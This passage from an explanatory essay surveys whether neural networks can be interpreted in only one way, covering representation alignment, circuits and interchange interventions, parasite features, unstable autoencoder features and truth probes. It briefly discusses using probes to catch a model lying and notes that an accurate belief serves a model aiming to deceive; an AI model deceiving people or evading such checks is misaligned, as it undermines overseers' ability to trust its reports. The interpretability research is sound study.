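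They also found that the most recent language models no longer aligned better with vision. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend continues if the captions are clean and informative, but also finds, as they did, that models of the same kind of data are much more alike than a vision model and a language model. Both findings could be right, since better captions might improve the match between broad categories without making the details agree. Koepke and colleagues tried richer captions and still found no fine-grained agreement.

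In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) try to replace the hypothesis with a theorem. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns from pairs of observations to give the members of each pair similar embeddings while keeping the embeddings as a whole spread out. Suppose every state of the world corresponds to exactly one picture and one text, and the pairs of pictures and pairs of texts come from the same pairs of states. We can then replace each picture or text with its state, which makes the vision and text training problems identical. If the solution is unique up to a rotation, perfectly trained vision and text models must have the same embeddings up to a rotation.

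The theorem doesn't determine which rotation it is. The embeddings have equal variance in every direction and no correlations, so a rotation leaves these statistics unchanged, as with the two Gaussian abilities. If each embedding is a list of k numbers, k sufficiently varied matched pairs of pictures and texts determine the rotation, which means hundreds of pairs for models like theirs. Without matched pairs, the researcher needs finer structure, such as clusters at uneven distances, which Dar's method uses.

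The theorem's assumptions are strong. "A dog on a beach" is a good caption for thousands of photographs, so real texts don't determine a state of the world, as Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge. Still, the theorem suggests a better way to train text models. Two people's captions for one photograph share little except the scene, whereas the beginning and end of a document also share an author's vocabulary and style. Balestriero and LeCun therefore expect models trained by next-token prediction to align only partly with vision models. They trained a text model with 109 million parameters (adjustable numbers) on the texts that accompany images on the web, and it shared 18.4% of its neighbours with a vision model on Huh's test. The best language model they evaluated, which has 72 billion parameters, shared 15.4%. The smaller model is impressively efficient, but about eight in ten of its neighbours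 still differed from the vision model's.

Agreement between models can also have causes other than reality. People choose what to photograph and write about, and most large models learn from what people put on the internet. If two models place weddings close to cakes, they may have learned this from human customs and habits of photography. We would learn more from agreement between models with different data sources, such as one trained on human writing and another on recordings made by unattended instruments.

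### What are the matched codes about?

Jha and colleagues could find out what the Enron emails were about because they could run one of the two models on any text they liked and see which embedding came out. If they had had only two collections of embeddings, with no texts and neither model, vec2vec might still have let them match an embedding in one collection to an embedding with the same meaning in the other. But they would not have known what that meaning was.

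Even then, we can learn something about the content from a match. Two large, unconnected collections would be very unlikely to have the same detailed structure, so both probably reflect a common source, which must have enough structure to explain the match. Knowing that the source is English email narrows down the content a great deal. But this is the kind of help Lässig got from his context.

Matching more codes doesn't rule out proxy interpretations. Suppose a proxy function pairs each email with a different one, and we reinterpret both collections so that every embedding stands for the proxy of the email it came from. Embeddings that had the same content before still do, and we can shift the meaning of "similar" to match. The reason to reject this interpretation is that the model produced each embedding from the original email, not its proxy. This causal fact would hold even if no other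 model had ever existed.

Even this causal fact leaves more than one interpretation open. Suppose an employee writes an email about a lunch order, and a model turns it into an embedding. We could say the embedding represents the email or the lunch. Emails about similar lunches tend to use similar words, so the embeddings' structure fits both readings. The causal chain also includes both, since it runs from the lunch through the email to the embedding. Someone who wants a single answer has the same difficulty as with the frog, whose signal could be about the fly's appearance or about food.

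## Does a trained network carry out one identifiable algorithm?

Researchers who have a whole network, and not just its embeddings, can also study what the network does with its states. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that these researchers know every weight exactly, can repeat an experiment perfectly and can change any part of the network precisely. Neither Quine's translator nor the neuroscientists who tagged memories in mice had comparable access. If several accounts of what a network does still fit equally well, poor instruments are not the reason.

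*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by finding a simpler algorithm inside it that people can understand. Researchers in the field often write as if each behaviour had only one such algorithm.

### Circuits and swaps

Such an explanation has to describe an algorithm and locate it in the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that recognises rectangles. Some neurons might detect edges, others right angles, and a last group might check that there are four right angles.

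A *circuit* is a set of neurons and connections within a network that leads from the inputs to the outputs. Researchers look for a circuit that produces the same outputs as the whole network when they remove everything else. They then try to work out what each neuron in the circuit computes.

Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for its variables in the network. This requires an *alignment map*, a function that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. The simplest kind assigns each variable to its own neurons. A more flexible map first describes a layer in new coordinates, perhaps by rotating the axes as the psychologist did with mathematical and verbal ability, and then assigns each variable to some of the new coordinates. The change of coordinates must be reversible so that researchers can alter a variable and translate the result back into activations.

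To test a map, researchers use *interchange interventions*. They run the network on two inputs, copy the value of one variable from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, illustrate this with addition. Suppose the hypothesis is that a language model adds two-digit numbers in the way children learn at school:

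| | Ones | Carry | Tens | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 | 7 + 4 = 11, so write 1 | 1 | 2 + 6 + 1 = 9 | 91 |
| 18 + 11 | 8 + 1 = 9 | 0 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 29 |
| 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11 | write 1 | 0 | 2 + 6 + 0 = 8 | 81 |

The researcher runs the model on 18 + 11 and uses the map to read the coordinate that supposedly holds the carry. She then runs the model on 27 + 64, replaces that coordinate's value with the one from the first sum, translates the result back into activations and lets the model finish. If it answers 81, which is the algorithm's result without the carry, the model's output matches the algorithm's for this swap. The share of swaps for which the outputs match is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

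This test is demanding because 81 is the wrong answer to both sums, so the model's skill at adding isn't enough for the map to pass. But researchers usually find the map by training it on many swaps until the outputs match the algorithm's predictions, so the map may learn to produce the match by itself.

### One small network, thousands of explanations

Here is a network for XOR that is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x and y, and two hidden neurons:

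h₁ = x + y
h₂ = max(0, 2x + 2y − 1)
output = 3h₁ − 2h₂

| Inputs equal to 1 | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 3 | 0 |

An output above 0.5 counts as true. XOR is true when OR is true and AND is false, so we might look for OR and AND in the hidden neurons. If we count h₁ as true at 1 or above and h₂ as true only at 3, then h₁ computes OR and h₂ computes AND. If we instead count h₁ as true only at 2 and h₂ as true at 1 or above, then h₁ computes AND and h₂ computes OR. Both interpretations fit all four inputs, much as Shagrir's three-level device could compute AND or OR depending on how we group its middle voltages.

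Swapping a neuron's value between runs can distinguish the two interpretations of h₁, as OR or as AND. Suppose we run the network with both inputs at 1, but replace h₁ with its value from a run with both inputs at 0. The output is 3 × 0 − 2 × 3 = −6, which counts as false. If h₁ is OR, the swap made OR false and left AND true, so the output should be false, as it is. If h₁ is AND, the swap made AND false and left OR true, so the output should have been true. Treating h₁ as OR also correctly predicts the result of every other single-neuron swap, so in this case the test favors that interpretation.

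Méloux and colleagues found many ways to interpret a single small trained network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, and it was small enough for them to list every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all. This count excludes differences that come from exchanging 0 and 1. It also covers only interpretations that assign a gate to a single neuron, so the true number is higher.

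The team then started instead from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could stand for their variables. They found 159 mappings that passed every swap, not counting any that a broader mapping already included. Each algorithm fitted some of these mappings. If all 159 were equally likely, a researcher who knew everything about the network would still have about 7.3 bits of uncertainty about how it computes XOR.

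These explanations were meant to compete. People can often explain the same thing in different ways without disagreeing, because they have different questions or use different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues ruled this out by fixing the behaviour to explain and the kind of explanation they wanted. On their definition, two explanations conflict if they involve different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

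That definition may be too strict about circuits. Some of the 85 circuits may be spare parts that could each do the job, just as an aeroplane with two engines may be able to fly on either. Having several such circuits would not mean having incompatible explanations of the network. The hundreds of interpretations of a single circuit are harder to dismiss, because they are conflicting accounts of what the same neurons compute.

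### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on many networks trained to compute various logic gates. Leaving out networks for which a search found nothing, the median number of explanations rose steeply with size:

| Search | 2 neurons per hidden layer | 5 neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Starting from algorithms | 8 | 3,700 |

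Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping that passed, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The figures for circuits are again too low, because the team had to skip the largest circuits.

Training a network on several tasks had the opposite effect. With three neurons per hidden layer, the number of explanations fell as the team increased the number of gates to four, and did not change significantly after that. An extra task works a little like extra ciphertext, since any explanation must also fit how the same neurons perform that task.

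The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They couldn't list all its circuits, so they studied its last few layers separately and found 3,209 working circuits there. Each still works if we attach it to all the earlier layers, so the whole network has at least 3,209.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that such networks are very different from large language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at a larger scale should explain why. This is fair, although the enormous numbers may not carry over to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs and leaves much of even a tiny network unused, while a language model uses the same neurons for a vast range of tasks.

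The team report that simplicity, in the sense of having the smallest circuit, could not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject a completely different explanation. A researcher would also have to decide whether to count neurons, connections or gates, and a different measure could favour a different explanation, as with green and grue.

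### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if there is no limit on how complicated an alignment map can be. They proved that some map will then fit any network to any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can.
2. No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
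3. In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
4. The algorithm's variables fit into the network's layers in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The addition example shows roughly how the proof works. Because no layer loses information, each sum produces different activations, so a map can work like a gigantic lookup table. It identifies the sum from the activations, computes the carry itself, and puts the carry in one coordinate and everything else in the others. When a researcher replaces the carry from 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, she gets a carry of 0 with everything else from 27 + 64, a combination that no real sum produces. The map can translate this combination into any activations it has not already used, including some that make the network answer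 81. The third assumption ensures that such activations exist.

Suppose an algorithm checks whether the first number is prime, adds 1 to the total if it is, and subtracts that 1 at the end. Some map would make the network pass every swap test for this algorithm too, despite its pointless step. The theorem is related to Putnam's proof about automata, but it is more troubling because the map also predicts the results of interventions.

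Sutter and colleagues then tested whether researchers could learn such maps in practice. They gave language models sentences in which two people, say Juana and Kristi, find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody. The model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one internal variable, which records whether the sentence names the giver first or second. They tried to fit this algorithm to Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters.

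Only the models with 160 million parameters or more had learned the task. Yet with flexible non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted models of every size perfectly before any training, when their weights were random. A model with random weights can't choose the right name, so it is hard to believe that it contains an algorithm for doing so. The map must have supplied what was missing. (The fifth assumption of the theorem fails here, so this result goes beyond what the team had proved.)

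They note that the theorem guarantees only that a map exists, and that the map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, or memorising examples instead of learning a general pattern. Nothing guarantees that researchers could learn such a map from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new inputs. The learned maps worked on new sentences that reused names from the training sentences, but accuracy was low when the test sentences contained only new names.

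That is a good reason to test maps on inputs that differ systematically from the training examples. Whether the giver came first or second doesn't depend on her name, so a map that identified a real variable for it should have worked for new names. The test rules out this map, but it can't rule out every bad one, since a map could work for all the names tried and fail for others.

### Should the maps be simple?

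We could also allow only simple maps. Most researchers use linear ones because they assume that networks store information along straight directions, an idea called the *linear representation hypothesis*. It has some exceptions. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Researchers may therefore miss real variables if they allow only linear maps, but they will find variables that aren't there if they allow any map. This is the dilemma in the paper's title, and the team knows of no principled way to decide how complex the maps should be.

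Their own results suggest a partial answer. They followed the 410-million-parameter model through training. It started to get the names right only after about 3,000 steps, but their most complicated map fitted almost perfectly from the beginning, so that map's success isn't evidence of what the model learned. Linear maps failed before training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own, coming close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. Their success is therefore evidence of something the model learned. Researchers can run this comparison for any kind of map without first deciding how networks store information.

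Sutter and colleagues admit that this result draws them to the linear hypothesis but that they can't give a formal argument for it. They also found that linear maps were sometimes more accurate on swaps than the model was on ordinary sentences, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* shows how a linear map can go wrong. A competent English model will continue both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". So a good map should not support the hypothesis that a masculine subject makes the verb singular and a feminine subject makes it plural.

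Suppose somebody adds a neuron to the model that records the subject's gender as g = −1 for masculine and g = +1 for feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything the model does. The model also has a direction n that controls the verb. For simplicity, suppose the model predicts "are" when n is positive and "is" when n is negative, and that a singular subject gives n = −0.5.

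Instead of g and n, a researcher can describe the same states by their sum, S = g + n, and their difference, D = g − n. Apart from a change of scale, she has only turned the axes by 45 degrees. She then copies S from the sentence about the woman into the sentence about the man:

| | S | D | g = (S + D)/2 | n = (S − D)/2 | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| Woman | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | is |
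| Man, with S from woman | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | are |

The gender came from a neuron that does nothing, and the change to the verb came from an unrelated direction. Only the researcher's choice of coordinates connects them, but the result looks as if the subject's gender has changed the verb. The paper calls this a *parasite feature*, one that joins a direction that distinguishes the inputs to a causally unrelated direction that steers the output.

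Real models already have many directions that distinguish inputs without affecting the task, so an extra neuron is unnecessary. Sutter and colleagues prove that if one direction separates two groups of inputs clearly enough, and another steers the output, some reversible linear map can join the two and pass the swap test. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. With a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, they made gender control the verb in a Pythia model with a billion parameters.

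Nobody would be fooled by this, since the model predicts "is" for women as well as men when no one intervenes on it. The carry in addition is more likely to mislead, because it is a sensible hypothesis about a model that can add. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, gets more than 99% of two-digit sums right. A benchmark published in 2025 proposed the carry as one of its variables, but researchers could not find it in the model with rotations. Sutter and colleagues found a map that made the swaps work, then checked whether the model used what they had found.

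They first removed the two dimensions that the map relied on. If the model needed them to carry digits, it should have started to get sums wrong, but its accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. When they removed two dimensions at random, accuracy averaged 99.12%, with a spread of 0.13 points over ten trials. The drop is a little larger than this spread, so the dimensions may not be completely unused, but the model clearly doesn't depend on them. However, language models can sometimes make up for a missing part, so a small drop doesn't prove that the part was unused.

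They also trained maps in which the carry changed the answer by a number other than 10, and reached an accuracy of at least 96.6% for every number from 1 to 9. This seems to me the most damaging result, because no sensible method of adding has a carry that adds 3 to the answer. If maps of this kind can make the carry change the answer by any amount, their success with 10 is no evidence that the model carries. The model might still have a carry variable, stored in a way that these maps can't isolate.

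Sutter and colleagues add that a parasite feature could be the only one to pass a test. Finding only one map that fits would therefore not show that the map describes what the network does.

### Do autoencoders find the same features?

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the variables before looking for them. Researchers can also use a second network to find candidate variables. A *sparse autoencoder* learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each state of the original network as a sum of a few of them. One state might be 3.1 times feature 12 plus 0.8 times feature 4,007, plus a few other terms. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and try to describe what it responds to.

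An autoencoder starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If a language model has one true set of features, autoencoders with different seeds should all find it, though they may list the features in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with two autoencoders of about 32,000 features each, trained on the same layer of the same small Pythia model with the same data in the same order. They paired features across the two autoencoders to maximize the average similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both for the weights that detect the feature and for those that write it back.

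Only 42% of the features were shared. Among nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Two much larger dictionaries, trained on Llama 3 8B from different seeds, shared 30% of their features.

Some of the features that didn't reappear were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest feature in the other autoencoder responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. So a feature that people can easily understand may still depend on the seed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

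In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found greater overlap. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and an average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features turned up in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The higher figure is compatible with the earlier one because they used dictionaries half the size, which Paulo and Belrose had found to increase the overlap. They also compared only the weights that write a feature back.

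Removing the stable features damaged the autoencoder's reconstructions and the language model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned word fragments 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features, whose descriptions more often mentioned phrases.

Gerasimov and colleagues' findings about the unstable features are more relevant to whether the network has features of its own. Individual features appeared in some runs but not others, yet together they covered much the same part of the space of activations in every run. Different runs seem to describe the same region with different axes, as the rival psychologists did with Gaussian abilities. When the team built artificial data with known features of this kind, the autoencoders recovered the right region but not the original features.

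How much of a dictionary is stable also depends on how many features the researcher allows to be active at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable with a limit of 64, about 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Autoencoders favour some axes over others because of sparsity, so perhaps it isn't surprising that relaxing it lets the axes vary. For networks that solve physics equations, *PhysSAE* (2026) reports an average similarity of only about 0.35 between matched features, and describes this as a sign that different seeds had led to different but equally valid descriptions. Its measure of how localised the causal effects were still stayed stable.

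Gerasimov and colleagues also built new autoencoders out of the features that reappeared most often, and these reconstructed the activations about as well as ordinary ones. A dictionary can apparently be made reproducible with little loss of accuracy. But reproducible features may not be the ones the model itself uses, since every run used the same kind of autoencoder and the same data, and could have the same biases. A plausible description of a feature doesn't show that the model uses it either. The team cites work from 2025 in which autoencoders trained on language models with random weights also produced features that seemed to make sense.

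### Living with several explanations

Perhaps we shouldn't expect a single answer. Philosophers of science who defend *explanatory pluralism* think the world is too complicated for one explanation to cover everything, and that several can be useful for different purposes. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions, so physicists use whichever is more convenient.

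Researchers have had a dispute of this kind over alignment maps. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and others described swaps that worked by activating normally dormant pathways, and argued that explanations based on these swaps misrepresent the network. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the explanations could still be used to predict and control the network's behaviour. If we want explanations only for prediction and control, it may not matter that many of them fit the same network.

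But explanations that serve one purpose equally well may not be equally good for another. An engineer can use the parasitic carry to change 91 to 81, so it is useful for steering the model. But removing the two dimensions that supposedly hold the carry would not stop the model from adding, since it still gets 98.8% of its sums right without them. Someone who accepts several explanations therefore has to say what each is for, and can't assume that one that works for steering will also work for repairs or safety checks.

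This is also the best argument for combining tests. Méloux and colleagues recommend explanations that pass several kinds of test, and suggest that an explanation should also have to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. The carry passed the swap test but failed when Sutter and colleagues removed it or tested it on adding 3. The map for Juana and Kristi failed when the names changed. No list of tests is guaranteed to leave exactly one explanation, but each of these tests ruled out an explanation that had looked perfect.

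Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful. They argue that a network can generalise to new data only if it has learned some of the structure in the old data, and that researchers can find this structure. They call the ideal account of it the network's *ur-explanation* and argue that it is unique. On their view, an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so matching only the final outputs isn't enough. They also propose a *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn. They think the field can succeed only if this conjecture is true.

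Their definition of faithfulness rules out an explanation that matches only the network's outputs. It is less clear whether the definition avoids the theorem about alignment maps. A complete list of the weights would match every activation exactly, but it wouldn't help anyone understand the network better. A short explanation in terms of carries and digits is easier to understand, but we can compare it with the activations only after choosing an alignment map to define which activations count as a carry.

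The argument from generalisation is stronger. The network that Méloux and colleagues studied in most detail had only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, and it saw all of them in training. It never had to generalise very far, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi can reasonably say that training put little pressure on it to settle on one algorithm. Networks that learned several gates had fewer explanations, which also fits their view. Researchers can't feasibly list every circuit in a language model, so they can't check the conjecture there by counting.

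## Can a language model's states be read as beliefs in only one way?

Researchers can look for one variable in a language model without working out the rest of its algorithm. Many have looked for a state that records whether a statement is true. If a model had such a state and used it, researchers could compare what the model writes with what it believes, and perhaps catch it lying. But a state can match the truth in every test sentence without being a belief, and it can record what someone other than the model believes.

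### What a probe finds

A *probe* is a small program, separate from the model, that researchers train to work out some property of a text from the model's internal state. The probe never sees the text itself. To look for truth, they might run the model on thousands of statements such as "Paris is in France" and save h, the list of numbers that one layer produces at the last token. They then choose a list of weights w and a number b so that

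p = σ(w·h + b)

is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose h has only two entries, w is (2, −1) and b is 0. A state of (2, 1) gives z = 3 and p = 0.95, while a state of (0, 2) gives z = −2 and p = 0.12. Researchers call w a *truth direction*, because moving the state along w raises p.

A successful probe shows that the state carries information about truth, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe could perfectly read the gender neuron from the last section, even though that neuron had no outgoing connections.

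The probe may also have found something that only correlates with truth in the test sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe a case from their earlier work. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained accurate probes on statements such as "Penguins can fly", but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added statements such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

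Labels cause another difficulty because they record whether a statement is true, not whether the model believes it. If the model is wrong about a statement, a perfect probe for its beliefs would seem to make a mistake. Also, people can label only the statements whose truth they already know.

### Searching without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by relying on logic. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* or CCS, takes a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts, one that answers yes and one that answers no. It runs the model on both. From each state it subtracts the average for texts with the same answer, so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting the word "yes". The probe then gives the "yes" text a probability p⁺ of being true and the "no" text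 a probability p⁻. Training minimises the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could achieve this by always outputting one half, so the confidence term, on the right, penalises the probe unless at least one probability is near zero.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
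|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

CCS doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true", because a probe that labels "cats are mammals" true can have the same loss as one that labels it false. For their tests, Burns and colleagues tried both labelings and kept the more accurate one. They note that conjunctions could in principle show which labeling is right. If the labels were reversed, "A and B" would behave like "A or B", just as swapping the labels on a logic gate turns AND into OR.

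Across ten sets of questions and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues left a sixth model out of the average because it had already been trained on most of the questions. They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrong answers to other questions. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS still got 83.8% right from UnifiedQA's states, which suggests that the model had information it wasn't using in its answers.

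### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to be so consistent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can be just as consistent. For example, a probe could assign p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to questions with an even number of letters, and the reverse to the rest. Each pair sums to one and contains a zero, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible. There are 2^1000, or about 10^301, ways to sort a thousand questions into two groups, and each has a probe with zero loss.

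This proves that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe could express them or that training would find them. In practice, CCS tends to find whatever feature is most prominent in the model's states. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, published in 2024, notes that CCS implicitly assumes that knowledge is the most prominent feature left after it subtracts the averages.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this assumption on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. CCS normally did well at telling whether a film review was positive or negative. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each text, its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, perfectly separated the texts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". Probes trained with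 labels still classified the reviews well, so the model's states still carried information about the reviews' sentiment.

In a more realistic experiment, the text included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". CCS now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. However, Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may not have been tracking her opinion. If Alice thinks the review is positive, the text that ends in "positive" contains two matching words and the text that ends in "negative" does not. Exactly one text in each pair has matching words, just as exactly one is true, so a probe that detected the match would be just as consistent and would fit the results equally well.

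They also tried leaving Alice's opinion unstated. The prompt showed her classifying texts by topic and always answering wrongly about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given. These probes did well on other topics, so this wasn't a general failure. Two simpler methods that also use no labels still mostly gave the correct topic.

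Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to affect future methods too. Text on the internet expresses the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, so keeping track of them all would help a model predict it, and each set of beliefs may be roughly consistent. Burns has suggested that there might be few enough truth-like features to check one by one. Even then, researchers would need questions on which the candidates differ, and a way to tell which one is the model's own view.

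### How far do truth probes generalise?

Researchers who train probes with labels can test them on kinds of statement left out of training. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) did this in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* for nine tasks and four open models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. They trained a separate linear probe at every layer. The table gives examples from four of the tasks, and the depth at which a probe trained on each task starts to work well in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers.

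| Task | Example of a true statement | Where its probe works |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | early to middle layers |
| Negation | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | early to middle layers |
| Counting | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | late layers |
| Arithmetic | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | late layers |

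They scored each probe by how often it would rank a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means the probe gets every comparison backwards. Probes trained on simple facts scored almost 1 on such facts from layer 4 onwards, but the same probes scored about 0 on negated statements in layers 4 to 10. A probe that detected whether a city and a country belong together would produce the same pattern, because the city and country match in true statements without "not" and in false statements with "not".

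The reversal disappeared in the middle layers, where probes trained on simple facts also worked on negated ones. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation related to truth lay along a direction that reverses when a statement is negated, and how much along one that stays the same. The shares were about 38% and 10% at layer 7 and about 33% each at layer 12. In later layers, the direction that stays the same accounted for more of the variation. An earlier team had studied only layer 12 and concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional space. Poulis and colleagues think that team had observed the model partway through the shift from one direction to the other.

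The middle-layer direction is a better candidate for truth because it passed a test that the early one failed. But it was reliable mainly when the model was recalling facts, and less reliable when the model had to keep track of intermediate results. Telling the model to judge whether each statement was correct also changed the direction, and sometimes helped it generalise. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that only some language models have a consistent truth direction, and that this is closely related to how capable they are.

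Training probes on more kinds of statement can help them generalise. Poulis and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which probes trained on a single task generalised badly, but probes trained on more than 40 datasets did better. They also cite a 2026 proposal that probes may fail to generalise between empirical, logical and fictional truths. "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" is true only in the stories, so it isn't obvious whether a probe for belief should classify it as true.

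### Four conditions for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that training a language model to predict the next word does not rule out its having beliefs, because tracking the truth could help it predict. Similarly, natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, and humans came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling a state a belief, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

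*Accuracy* requires the state to be right about most things the model should know. It resembles Davidson's principle of charity. But researchers can test it only on settled questions, where being true correlates with being easy to verify online and being accepted by scientists.

*Coherence* requires the state to respect logic and to stay the same when a claim is rephrased. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that this is too weak on its own, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe would also be fairly coherent. A strict enough test might rule out that state. If one person believes A and B, another believes only A, and a third believes only B, then two of the three believe A and two believe B, but only one believes both. However, a state that tracked what is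 true in a consistent novel could pass any test of logic.

*Uniformity* requires the same decoder to work for every subject, from cities to job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this mainly on practical grounds, since people want to read a model's beliefs about subjects they have no labels for. The reversal Poulis and colleagues found counts against uniformity in the early layers. A more complicated decoder could still be uniform, for example if researchers had a good theory of which layer to read for each kind of statement.

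*Use* requires the model to rely on the state as it would on a belief. Suppose someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, and it recommends the umbrella. Researchers then shift its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the state as a belief. This test is harder for beliefs than for grammar. Changing a subject from plural to singular should turn "are" into "is", but the effects of changing a belief also depend on the model's goals. An accurate belief is as useful to a model that aims to deceive people as to one that aims to inform them.

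Together, the conditions would reject the banana probe and the early-layer direction. They don't guarantee that exactly one state will pass, and Herrmann and Levinstein don't claim they do. Their aim is to find states that are useful to treat as beliefs.

### Goals as well as beliefs

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues for interpreting AI systems in terms of *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that something is so, or wanting or intending it to be so. He thinks a list of active concepts leaves out too much. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The list also wouldn't show whether the system expects a war or has one as its goal. To avoid a dispute about whether machines have minds, he defines attitudes broadly enough to include a thermostat's target temperature.

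The ideal result would be a *thought log*, a running list of a system's most important attitudes. Lewis asked how an interpreter could work out a person's beliefs and desires from the physical facts about him. Chalmers asks how an interpreter could do the same for a network, given its weights, activations and history and any relevant facts about its surroundings.

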